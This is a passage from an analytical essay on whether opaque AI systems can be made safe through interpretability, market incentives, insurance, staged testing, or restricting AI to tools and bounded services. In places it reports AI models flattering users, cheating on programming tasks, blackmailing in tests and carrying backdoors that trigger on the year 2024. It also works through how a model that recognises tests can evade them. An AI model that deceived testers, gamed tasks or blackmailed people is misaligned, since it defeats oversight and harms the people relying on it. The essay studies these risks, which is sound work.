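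The usual reply is that the dangerous behaviour can't appear until systems are strong enough to benefit from it. Karnofsky's *AI safety seems hard to measure*, on Cold Takes, compares this to studying human medicine using only lab mice. Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers must get everything right before an AI can resist correction, because afterwards it will be too late. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between the two periods. They argue that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and that AI systems will spend a long time in the same middle range, where people can still learn from mistakes.

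The reply is partly persuasive, because a forecast of disaster and a forecast of steady improvement can make the same predictions about every system built so far, in which case today's good behaviour doesn't favour either. But evidence that favours neither forecast can't support the near-certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The time between the first serious failures and the first irreversible one matters more than the dispute over method, because correction by trial and error would have to happen in that time.

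The charge of being untestable has much less force against the five premises than against the prediction of extinction. Premise 1 would be false if researchers could routinely explain most of what a frontier model does. Premise 2 would be in doubt if customers paid extra for models that somebody can explain, and premise 3 would be in doubt if they mostly bought advice, or agents that stop when the task is done. Premise 4, about rivalry, would be weakened if companies delayed a release for safety and kept their customers. Premise 5 is the hardest to test, because a system whose goal is approval and a system whose goal is to be helpful will both do well on most tests people can think of.

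## The case that markets and science will favour systems people understand

Optimists about understanding mostly reject premise 2, which holds that companies profit from capability immediately, while the benefits of understanding come later and go mostly to others. They expect engineers, customers, insurers and scientists to want AI systems they can explain, each for selfish reasons, and companies to supply what these people will pay for. If they are right, the industry will move away from opaque systems without a deliberate change of course.

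Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, partly shares this view. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he calls people's ignorance of how AI models work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He describes a race between models' growing intelligence and interpretability, the research that tries to explain them, and he worries that interpretability will lose. But he also thinks explanations can be profitable, and he writes that Anthropic will try to profit from them.

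### Finding the fault

When a program goes wrong, an engineer can usually trace the fault to a line of code and change that line. Developers of neural networks have no method as good, so when a model behaves badly, they mostly retrain it on different data and see whether the behaviour goes away.

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and services, argues in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that developers will want to debug models as they debug software. Its main example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot flatter people extravagantly and urge them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that the model felt "off", but OpenAI learned how serious the problem was only from users. Goodfire thinks that good tools would have let OpenAI see what had changed inside the model and trace the change to particular training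 data.

Goodfire's larger ambition is what it calls intentional design, in which engineers would deliberately shape a model's internal concepts and mechanisms during training. The company would profit if developers believed in this approach, so evidence from people with less financial interest in it is useful.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability, collected examples of interpretability research proving useful in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see what an image classifier was responding to, and used it to find a design that beat the best existing ones. More recently, the discovery of the induction circuit, which continues repeated phrases, led to better versions of a rival to the transformer. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model,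 such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

The flattery episode is weaker evidence than Goodfire suggests. Potts points out that OpenAI detected the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the post-training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, the fix did not require finding a circuit. Potts is devoted to the field, but on safety he writes, "I still don't have a success story to point to".

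Cheaper methods also compete with interpretability for steering language models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which plain instructions and further training often worked better than methods based on the models' internals. Orgad and colleagues still expect interpretability to be useful against certain faults, such as made-up facts and vulnerability to deliberate attacks, that persist or get worse as models grow. Retraining a model to remove one fault is expensive and may introduce another. Potts would rely on huge amounts of adversarial testing for now, but he would also invest in interpretability for the long run because he expects the tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

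People who worry about the speed of AI progress have a different objection, which is that Potts's best examples all involve building a more capable model. If interpretability makes models better, it also speeds up the progress it is trying to keep up with. One reply is that developers will find improvements by trial and error anyway, and an improvement somebody understands is safer than one nobody does. This is a good reply for any single improvement, but it doesn't show that understanding will keep up with capabilities. A company that uses a discovery about circuits to train its next model faster will then have a new model whose circuits nobody has studied.

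### Buyers who need reasons

Some customers can't use a correct answer without the reason for it. Amodei gives the example of mortgage lending, where the law can require an explanation for a decision. He adds that many financial and safety-critical businesses avoid AI models because nobody can set firm limits on the mistakes a model might make, and a few mistakes could be very harmful. Amodei says Anthropic plans to seek a "unique advantage" in industries that pay a premium for explanations, and he tells competitors who dislike this to invest in interpretability too. If he is right about the premium, rivalry would push companies toward understanding their systems, the opposite of its effect in premise 4.

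However, a plausible explanation of a model's decision may sell as well as the real one. Suppose a bank's model refuses 100 applicants because of where they live, but gives high debt as the reason. A loan officer who checks the files might find that 80 of the applicants do have high debts, even though debt caused none of the refusals. To discover this, the officer would have to change the debts in an application, keep the address the same, and see whether the decision changed. A real explanation may take specialists months, while a language model can write a plausible one at almost no cost, and a buyer who can't tell them apart has no reason to pay more for the real one.

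Buyers are in a better position when they will later test the explanation they are given. Prima Mente, which applies AI to neuroscience, had a model that detected Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. According to a Goodfire customer story, the model might have been using any of a huge number of signals, and Prima Mente wanted to confirm particular biological markers by experiment and move toward approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. A false explanation from Goodfire would have wasted the laboratory's time on the wrong marker, and the laboratory might well have found out. So the market for genuine explanations probably works best where a wrong one would lose the buyer money. This is much more true of drug development than of lending, unless a regulator checks lenders' explanations.

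### Who pays for a failure

Liability and insurance could make poorly understood models expensive, even for companies that don't sell explanations of how their models work. A company that must compensate people for harm its model causes has a reason to find out why the harm happened and prevent it from happening again. An insurer that takes over the risk has the same reason, and can charge more to cover a model whose faults nobody can explain.

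Insurers have a precedent for examining the technology they cover. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, when boilers exploded rather often, sent inspectors to examine the ones it insured. But insurers can do without an explanation when they have a long record of claims. Car insurers charge young drivers more because young drivers crash more, and they don't need to know why. A new AI model has no such record, and all its copies share the same faults, so thousands of customers could make a claim in the same week. An insurer might therefore ask for an explanation before selling cover, but it might equally exclude AI from the policy.

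The more serious difficulty is that the worst losses would fall on outsiders and would be far too big for any company to repay. To put invented numbers on it:

- A developer worth $50 billion sells a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion.
- A court can't take more from the company than it has, so the company's own expected loss is at most $50 million.
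- Research costing $1 billion would halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent $5 billion of expected damage, which makes it an excellent bargain for society as a whole, but it would save the company only $25 million.

Even a developer worth $1 trillion would save only $500 million, half of what the research costs. Insurance helps only up to the limit of the policy. Governments could require far more insurance, or hold developers strictly liable as Aguirre proposes, but either would be a deliberate change in policy.

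A better reply is that large and small failures may have the same causes. A company has strong commercial reasons to work out why its sales agent lies to customers about refunds, and in doing so it may also learn why an agent would lie to the people overseeing it. This commercial work would then also give society some protection against disasters.

The protection an explanation gives depends on how thorough it is, and customers will not usually pay for a very thorough one. If a model does something harmful once in ten million uses, a business that makes 100,000 requests a year will see it about once a century. A developer that handles a billion requests a day will see it about a hundred times a day, so it has more reason to investigate than any of its customers. But neither will see a behaviour whose trigger has not yet occurred, such as the year 2024 in Hubinger's experiment. An explanation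 can therefore satisfy every paying customer and still fall well short of level 5, which means ruling a behaviour out.

### Products that do what people mean

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks ordinary engineering already guards against machines running amok. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he considers an AI that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town to do it. He calls such stories self-refuting because they assume that people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI would give it control without testing it, and that an AI able to rewire brains would misunderstand a simple request. Pinker sees balancing conflicting goals as part of intelligence, so he thinks a machine that sacrificed everything to one goal would be "artificially stupid" (quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*) and that nobody would want to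 buy it.

Pinker argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that laws, norms and institutions adapt technology to human purposes. For example, rich countries have long had the technology to put government cameras in every bar and bedroom, but democratic governments have not done so because they lack the will and the means to impose such surveillance on people used to saying what they want.

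Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is often mentioned alongside Pinker in this debate, but his argument is about motives more than products. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador write that AI never had to evolve, and so never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate one another.

Pinker was right to ridicule the idea of a robot that hears "kill the light" and shoots the lamp. Many people doubted him, but today's language models do interpret requests like that sensibly. However, he also wrote that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, partly because such a project would be "commercially dubious", when OpenAI and DeepMind were both already working toward it. That mistake is a reason to give somewhat less weight to his judgement of what the market would refuse to build.

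Pinker may be right about customers, but they want a machine that does what they mean, and developers can often deliver one through post-training and testing without being able to explain how it works. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect obedient products, but only an indirect reason to expect that developers will understand them. It would become a direct reason if testing were no longer enough to keep products obedient.

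### Knowledge inside the models

Even scientists who aren't worried about a model failing have a reason to look inside it. If it predicts something that no human can, it may have learned a fact or method that nobody knows yet.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract such knowledge from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal values and looked for directions that accounted for its plans using as few of those values as possible. They kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI system and that contained something found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

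Four grandmasters then took part in a three-stage experiment. They solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
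|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly wasteful detour weakened the enemy king by drawing the pawn forward, which made it possible to give up the queen profitably several moves later. The grandmaster understood the detour after seeing AlphaZero's analysis.

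Together the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, the new puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's analysis. The grandmasters also failed to learn at least one concept, which involved valuing space above material. They learned from well-chosen examples, as chess students usually do, and nobody explained the concepts to them in words, so the experiment is better evidence that people can absorb a machine's knowledge than that they can state it.

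The work on Prima Mente's model came closer to producing a statement. The model, Pleiades, has seven billion weights and was trained on human DNA and the chemical marks on it. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and researchers trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to recognise Alzheimer's from these fragments, using samples from 81 people, about half of them patients. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes how researchers at Goodfire split the model's internal values into features and found nine that accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine tracked the length of the fragments, which surprised the researchers because earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's to the chemical marks, not to length.

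The researchers then tested the idea without the big model. From 2,478 simple measurements of fragment length, they kept the 11 that proved most consistently useful and put them into a standard statistical formula that anybody can read. On 25 people from a separate study, the formula scored 0.78. This score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen patient as more likely to be ill than a randomly chosen healthy person. A coin toss would score 0.5. Similar formulas based on the chemical marks or on the types of cell the fragments came from scored 0.55 and 0.54. Combining all three sets of measurements raised the score to 0.84.

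With only 25 people, the estimates are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95 for the length formula and from 0.29 to 0.79 for the chemical marks, so the two overlap a good deal. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect how people collected the samples rather than the disease, but on its *Life Sciences* page it calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model. For now, the result is a promising hypothesis that needs testing on many more patients.

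Even so, scientists do seem to have an incentive to understand these models, because an explanation gave them something to test that a prediction alone could not. But they needed to understand only the features behind most of the model's performance. Someone trying to rule out a dangerous behaviour would have to examine the other features too. AlphaZero and Pleiades are also specialised models, very different from a chatbot that can browse the web. But Goodfire argues that specialised models are a good place to develop tools for all models, since researchers can check what they find against the physical world.

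### Steam engines and the theory of heat

Many optimists accept that practice is ahead of theory in AI but say this is normal for technology. LeCun made this case in 2017, after the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in a prize speech at the field's main conference. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun answered that the telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He argued that theorists like simple problems and take on a complicated one only once it matters in practice. He added that researchers had neglected neural networks for over a decade because the theory was missing, even though the networks worked.

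In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said he had been asking for simple experiments and simple theorems that would let people share what they knew, rather than for more mathematics.

The history broadly supports LeCun. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish his analysis of heat engines until 1824, and physicists stated the laws of thermodynamics only around 1850. Quanta Magazine (2021) describes the time between as a long, confusing period of experimentation. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook, calls the steam engine perhaps the original black box and says that thermodynamics led to tremendous improvements in efficiency.

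Researchers may also develop a theory of neural networks. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point to scaling laws and to simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly. They see complexity as the obstacle, since nothing about training is hidden. They admit that theory still plays little part in developers' day-to-day training of models.

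The comparison with steam has two weak points. One is that the first builders of steam engines, though they had no correct theory of heat, knew what each valve and piston was for because they had put it there. With neural networks the situation is almost the reverse, as people have the complete equations but can't explain most of the parts. The researcher Thomas Krendl Gilbert went further in an interview with VentureBeat, objecting that earlier engineers built on natural science and so understood the mechanisms they used. That overstates what the first builders of steam engines knew.

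The theory that Simon and colleagues foresee may not fill that gap. They want it to describe averages and sacrifice detail for insight, much as thermodynamics describes the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. Like the scaling laws, such a theory might predict a model's error rate accurately without showing whether the model will deceive someone in a particular case. Simon and colleagues leave questions about particular mechanisms to mechanistic interpretability, which they liken to biology.

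The argument's other weak point is the delay between building a technology and understanding it. People could wait a century for thermodynamics because no single steam engine could do irreparable damage to society. When a boiler exploded, it killed the people nearby, and engineers elsewhere could learn from it. AI developers may not have that long between the first serious failures and the first irreversible one.

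In April 2025 Amodei was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, which would be three to nine years before reliable diagnosis, although Anthropic's own target for diagnosis is earlier. He doesn't rely on commerce to close the gap. He asks other companies and academics to work on interpretability, and he wants governments to require developers to disclose their safety practices. He also wants limits on chip exports to China, so that democracies can gain a lead of a year or two and use part of it to understand their models.

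One reason for hope is that few people have tried to understand how AI systems work. Goodfire guessed in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers worldwide, and the company already uses AI agents for some of the work. If agents become good at this research, faster progress in AI would also mean faster progress in explaining it. But the small number of researchers could also count against the optimists, because companies would probably have hired more of them if explanations were as valuable to companies as optimists believe.

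Money may not be the main constraint. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, said in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he would like to spend a million dollars on a single training run for an interpretability tool, but that the field's methods were not yet good enough to justify the cost.

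## The case that testing and narrow tasks make full understanding unnecessary

Some researchers expect AI models to stay opaque for a long time and do not think this has to end badly. They argue that companies can test a system, limit what it can access, and give it more responsibility only after it has done well with less. Others add that most AI will give advice or do narrow jobs, so few systems will have open-ended goals.

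### Earning trust in stages

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the argument about testing and limits in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, which changed society enormously but slowly. Factories gained little from it for decades, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

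They use this delay to answer a famous thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more. They doubt that anyone would ever give such a system that job. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before letting it run a factory.

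In VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, Kapoor says that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. He thinks people can responsibly use and regulate a system without understanding its internals, as they do with most technologies, provided it works reliably under real conditions. He is probably right on both counts, but interpretability could still make safe behaviour much more likely, just as seat belts improve the odds of surviving a car crash without being necessary or sufficient for it.

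Misuse is the clearest case in which understanding a model isn't sufficient to make it safe. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, only that person knows whether it is for marketing or for stealing passwords. A complete explanation of the model wouldn't reveal the email's purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most of the defences to be outside the model, such as filters that catch fraudulent email whether a person or an AI wrote it.

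People who make this case don't want a person to approve every action, because that person will either approve actions without checking them or cause the company to lose business to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods from older kinds of engineering. A program should have access only to what its job requires. Its actions should be reversible where possible, and it should stop automatically when something crosses a safety threshold. For example, nobody would need to know how an agent that books flights chose an airline if its payment card had a $500 limit and it could buy only tickets that its owner could cancel.

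A spending limit stops an AI from overspending whatever the cause, including causes nobody has thought of. But it prevents only overspending, so an AI sales agent with a $500 limit can still lie to every customer it talks to.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that people are cautious comes from about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked inputs, largely for safety. This supports their claim that adoption is slow where the stakes are high. It is weaker evidence that opaque systems can do such work safely, because most of the systems were ones people can understand.

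They also point to self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the industry in safety, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. But they accept that market pressure worked much less well on social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to the product. A sales agent's lies may be more like the harms of social media, since many customers will never discover them.

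The forecasting group AI Futures Project disputes six of Kapoor and Narayanan's theses in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without making its aims match their own. Slow adoption is a poor safeguard in some areas. An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, without having to convince a hospital or regulator first. Criminals can also adopt AI quickly, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Their remedy for misuse is to make society more resilient, for instance by helping hospitals and power grids find their security holes before attackers do. But they say governments have invested too little in this so far, and they don't expect the transition to AI to be "smooth by default". So part of their reassurance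 depends on governments doing more than they do now.

### Small failures before large ones

Trusting AI in stages is safe only if serious faults first appear as minor ones. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave reasons to expect this in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). The classic arguments, mainly from Yudkowsky's essays and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, often imagine a single system that leaps far ahead of its predecessors. Garfinkel thought it more likely that abilities would grow gradually across many systems, so people would catch some AIs attempting deception before any could deceive them with catastrophic results. He compared this to children, who lie a lot even though adults often catch them.

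Garfinkel also doubted that anyone would build a highly capable machine first and decide on its goals afterwards. A cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust would rip open cushions and throw away dusty valuables. Its developers would see this in simulation and couldn't sell the robot until they found a better way to convey what people want from a cleaner. Getting the goals roughly right is therefore part of making the product work.

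He thought this argument was weaker for jobs whose results are hard to judge. A city-planning system might work well enough for people to use it but still pursue a slightly wrong goal, and people might not notice the damage for years. Karnofsky's fallible judge, who rewards whatever looks right to him, has the same problem.

Garfinkel also disputed the claim that AI will probably seek power because most possible goals would give it a reason to. He replied that most possible ways to build an aeroplane leave at least one window open. If a plane has ten windows, 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations of open and closed windows have at least one open, yet engineers reliably choose the one with all of them closed. This is a good answer to anyone who treats a system's goals as a random draw, but it doesn't address Cotra's view that training actively rewards the wrong goal.

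Garfinkel said his estimate of the chance of an existential accident had fallen roughly tenfold since he first read these arguments. He didn't claim to have refuted them, and compared himself to someone who finds gaps in a proof without showing that the theorem is false. He still supported more work on AI safety, and said his objections would weaken if progress turned out to be sudden.

Since 2020, models have flattered users, cheated on programming tasks and resorted to blackmail in tests, all before any irreversible disaster. Garfinkel predicted this, which counts in his favour. These warnings protect people only if developers correct the cause of the behaviour as well as the examples they catch.

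### Medicines that nobody could explain

Medicine is the most encouraging precedent for relying on things that nobody can explain. Chemists at Bayer synthesised aspirin in 1897, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not work out how it relieves pain until 1971. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the diabetes drug metformin in 1994, and researchers still disagree about how it works. American law requires a company to show in trials that a new drug is safe and effective, but not to explain how it works. Amodei calls people's ignorance about AI unprecedented in the history of technology, but that claim is hard to defend if medicines count as technology.

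Regulators rely on more than one test, however. A company typically tries a new drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds of patients and then often on thousands. Doctors prescribe it at a stated dose for a stated condition, and they report side effects after it goes on sale. So medicine already works much as Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to work.

Even so, trials can miss important harms. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a long trial found extra heart attacks and strokes that became apparent only after about 18 months of use. Some pharmacologists had reason to look for this danger before the trial confirmed it, because they partly understood how the drug worked and knew it suppressed a substance that helps prevent blood clots.

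AI also differs from drugs in ways that make trials less informative. A drug stays the same from year to year, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months. Drugs mostly harm the people who take them, but an agent can also harm people who never agreed to use it. Unlike a drug, an agent can look for another way to reach its goal when the usual way fails, and it can behave differently because it is in a trial.

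### What a clean test record proves

A short calculation shows how much reassurance testing can give. Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing each time it does a task. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this chance at 5 percent:

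(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would occur less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound, and the shortcut is known as the rule of three. The last column of this table shows how many failures the bound would still allow in a service with a billion uses a day:

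| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests can't show this. If the system fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so a tester who wants to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 needs about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000.

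Three million trials would be impossible for most drugs but can be practical for software. If a task takes ten minutes and a company runs 10,000 copies of the agent at once, it can finish all three million in 50 hours. But it can't do this with an agent meant to run a real shop for a year, because even 3,000 trials would require 3,000 shops. If the agent's goal has no end, a trial never finishes. Testing therefore works much better for bounded tasks, which are short, plentiful and easy to score.

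The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times. If the wording never affects the result, the 3,000 trials contain only as much information as 30, and the upper bound is about 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000.

Another assumption is that the system will meet the same conditions in use as in testing. If the tests leave out a kind of task that makes up 1 percent of real use, and the system always fails at it, the system can pass every test and still fail once in a hundred uses. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from Epic, a hospital software company, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The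 test records contained this information, but a hospital that needed a prediction would not have it yet.

More tests on the same records would not have exposed the fault, but someone who knew which inputs the tool relied on might have noticed it quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect better interpretability and auditing methods to catch such errors. Their example suggests that some understanding helps even people who rely mainly on testing.

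The most troublesome case is a model that can recognise a test. Suppose it misbehaves at a rate r in real use, but recognises a fraction q of tests and always behaves well in those. The failure rate in testing is then r(1 − q). After 3,000 clean trials, testers can say that this rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises 90 percent of tests, its real failure rate could be as high as 1 in 100, and if it recognises 99 percent, it could be as high as 1 in 10. If it recognises all of them, testers can't learn anything about r from a clean record, however many trials they run.

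Hubinger's models, which misbehaved only when the year was 2024, could have passed any number of tests set in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they regard this as an engineering problem. They think one advantage people will have in solving it is the ability to examine a model's internals, though they say its usefulness will depend partly on how much people invest in interpretability. So even the case for relying on testing includes examining a model's internals when the model may be able to recognise tests.

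### AI that only advises

We can also manage with less understanding of AI by narrowing what it does. The simplest way is to let it advise but not act. Karnofsky, who later wrote much of the case for worry, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He criticized Yudkowsky's research institute for neglecting the difference between tools and agents.

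Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like that route can ask for another. In his description, tools and agents both start by calculating the action A that would do most to increase some quantity P. An agent then carries out A, while a tool shows the user A, its probable results and the alternatives. He thought a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

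In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky classified this proposal as a planning "Oracle", a machine that answers questions about what to do. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* collects problems with such machines. The summary shown to the user might leave out a serious drawback or make a bad plan look good. Users who come to trust the tool will also check its answers less, much as drivers follow navigation systems without looking at a map.

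Karnofsky's distinction also depends on a separation that opaque systems lack. He wrote that a program can run as a tool if its programmers can separate calculating the best action from carrying it out. Programmers could do this with the software he had in mind, because people had written both steps. In a large language model, training produces the calculation together with the summary that users read, and people may have rewarded the summary for sounding convincing. Removing the model's access to a bank account makes it less dangerous but doesn't guarantee honest advice. Users still have to test the advice, check it independently, or look inside the model.

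### AI as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer at the Future of Humanity Institute, offered an alternative that doesn't require people to carry out every action themselves. He questioned the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its goals, and instead treated AI systems as products of research and development that perform tasks.

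Drexler's slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, give the argument step by step. Research and development is a collection of tasks, so AI can automate more and more of it. AI then helps to improve AI technology, without any single agent having to rewrite its own program. Eventually AI can develop a new service for almost any job people want done, which Drexler summarizes as "Automated service development is general intelligence."

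For example, a city that needs a bridge could ask one service for designs, a second to test them against floods and a third to estimate the costs, and officials would then choose a design. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes each service as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. No service would need a lasting goal of its own. But a combination of services can pursue a goal that no single service has, so Carlsmith's warning about dividing a chief executive's job among four systems applies here too.

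Drexler accepted that people might build agents. In a passage quoted in the forum entry *Comprehensive AI services*, he calls them "a class of service-providing products", meaning that they are one thing the technology can produce rather than what drives it. He also did not dismiss worries about agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that "their importance is assumed, not debated".

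### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern's essay is mainly a reply to Karnofsky, but it is also relevant to Drexler. The economic half of its argument is that if a person takes up half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast machine will only double the overall speed.

Suppose an AI takes five minutes to prepare an order and an employee takes five minutes to check it. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, it needs only three seconds, but each order still takes just over five minutes because of the check. Removing the employee would then make the process about a hundred times faster.

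The employee may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern describes computer-assisted chess competitions in which grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the players mainly chose among the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

A company can compromise by checking only a sample of the orders. If the employee checks one order in a hundred, checking adds an average of three seconds per order, so each one takes about six seconds. If 1 percent of the orders are bad, the employee will find about one bad order in every 10,000 orders and miss the other 99. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a fault exists, but it doesn't stop most instances of the fault from causing damage.

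Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Recordings of a robot arm moving at random might contain no successful grips to imitate, but an arm that tries its best guess and learns from the result can improve. Similarly, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself.

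These examples show that acting helps a system learn, but not that the finished system needs freedom to act in the world. AlphaGo's actions were moves on a board, in games that ended. A chess program that learned by playing millions of games can still be used just to show a player the best move. Some of Gwern's other examples are choices inside the network, such as which part of an image to examine more closely, and these choices give it no new power over anything outside it.

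Gwern also argues that an agent can always do a tool's job by answering and taking no other action, so the best agent must be at least as capable as the best tool. The logic is sound, but buyers care about risk as well as capability. Companies don't let most of their staff sign cheques, even though an employee with that power can do everything that one without it can. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

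### What the spread of agents supports

By 2026 the leading AI companies were selling agents that write software and operate web browsers, so Gwern's economic prediction looks right, as does Carlsmith's premise that there would be strong incentives to build systems that plan and act. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and building them makes business sense. Karnofsky's picture of a tool that leaves every action to people no longer describes the industry's direction well, although many people still use chatbots only for advice.

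The spread of agents is less of a problem for Drexler, who expected some services to be agents. Four years after his report, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he wrote that his abstract model of AI development fitted reality "quite well", though he admitted that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. He can still point out that many agents do bounded work. An agent's task of fixing a bug has a clear end, and the programmer can run the software to see whether the fix worked. Finding out how much of agents' work is like this requires records of how people use them.

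Even Gwern's examples of what people want from agents are mostly bounded tasks, such as finding a particular photo or getting to a destination without having to drive. But one example, "a money pump spitting cash at us", has no end point. A collection of bounded services may be enough for someone who wants a bridge, but someone who wants more money has a reason to keep the system running.

Because one general model can now do many different jobs, the boundaries also depend more on the user. A chess program can't manage investments, however its owner words the request, but a general model can fix a bug for one customer and trade shares for another. Its limits come mostly from the instructions and permissions each customer provides. An owner can turn a bounded task into an open-ended goal by changing "make 10 sales and stop" to "maximise sales". The thousands of tests the agent may have passed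 under the first instruction covered a different task.

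## How much of a leading model can be explained today

Even people who would rely mainly on testing want to look inside a model that may recognise a test. What they would learn depends on how far interpretability research has come. On the five-level scale, a company that trains a leading model has the full training recipe (level 1) and all of the model's numbers (level 2). Researchers have explained some mechanisms (level 3) and can sometimes predict untested behaviour (level 4). Nobody has reached level 5, which would mean examining the inside of a large language model and showing that it will never do a certain thing.

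### Solved, or hardly begun

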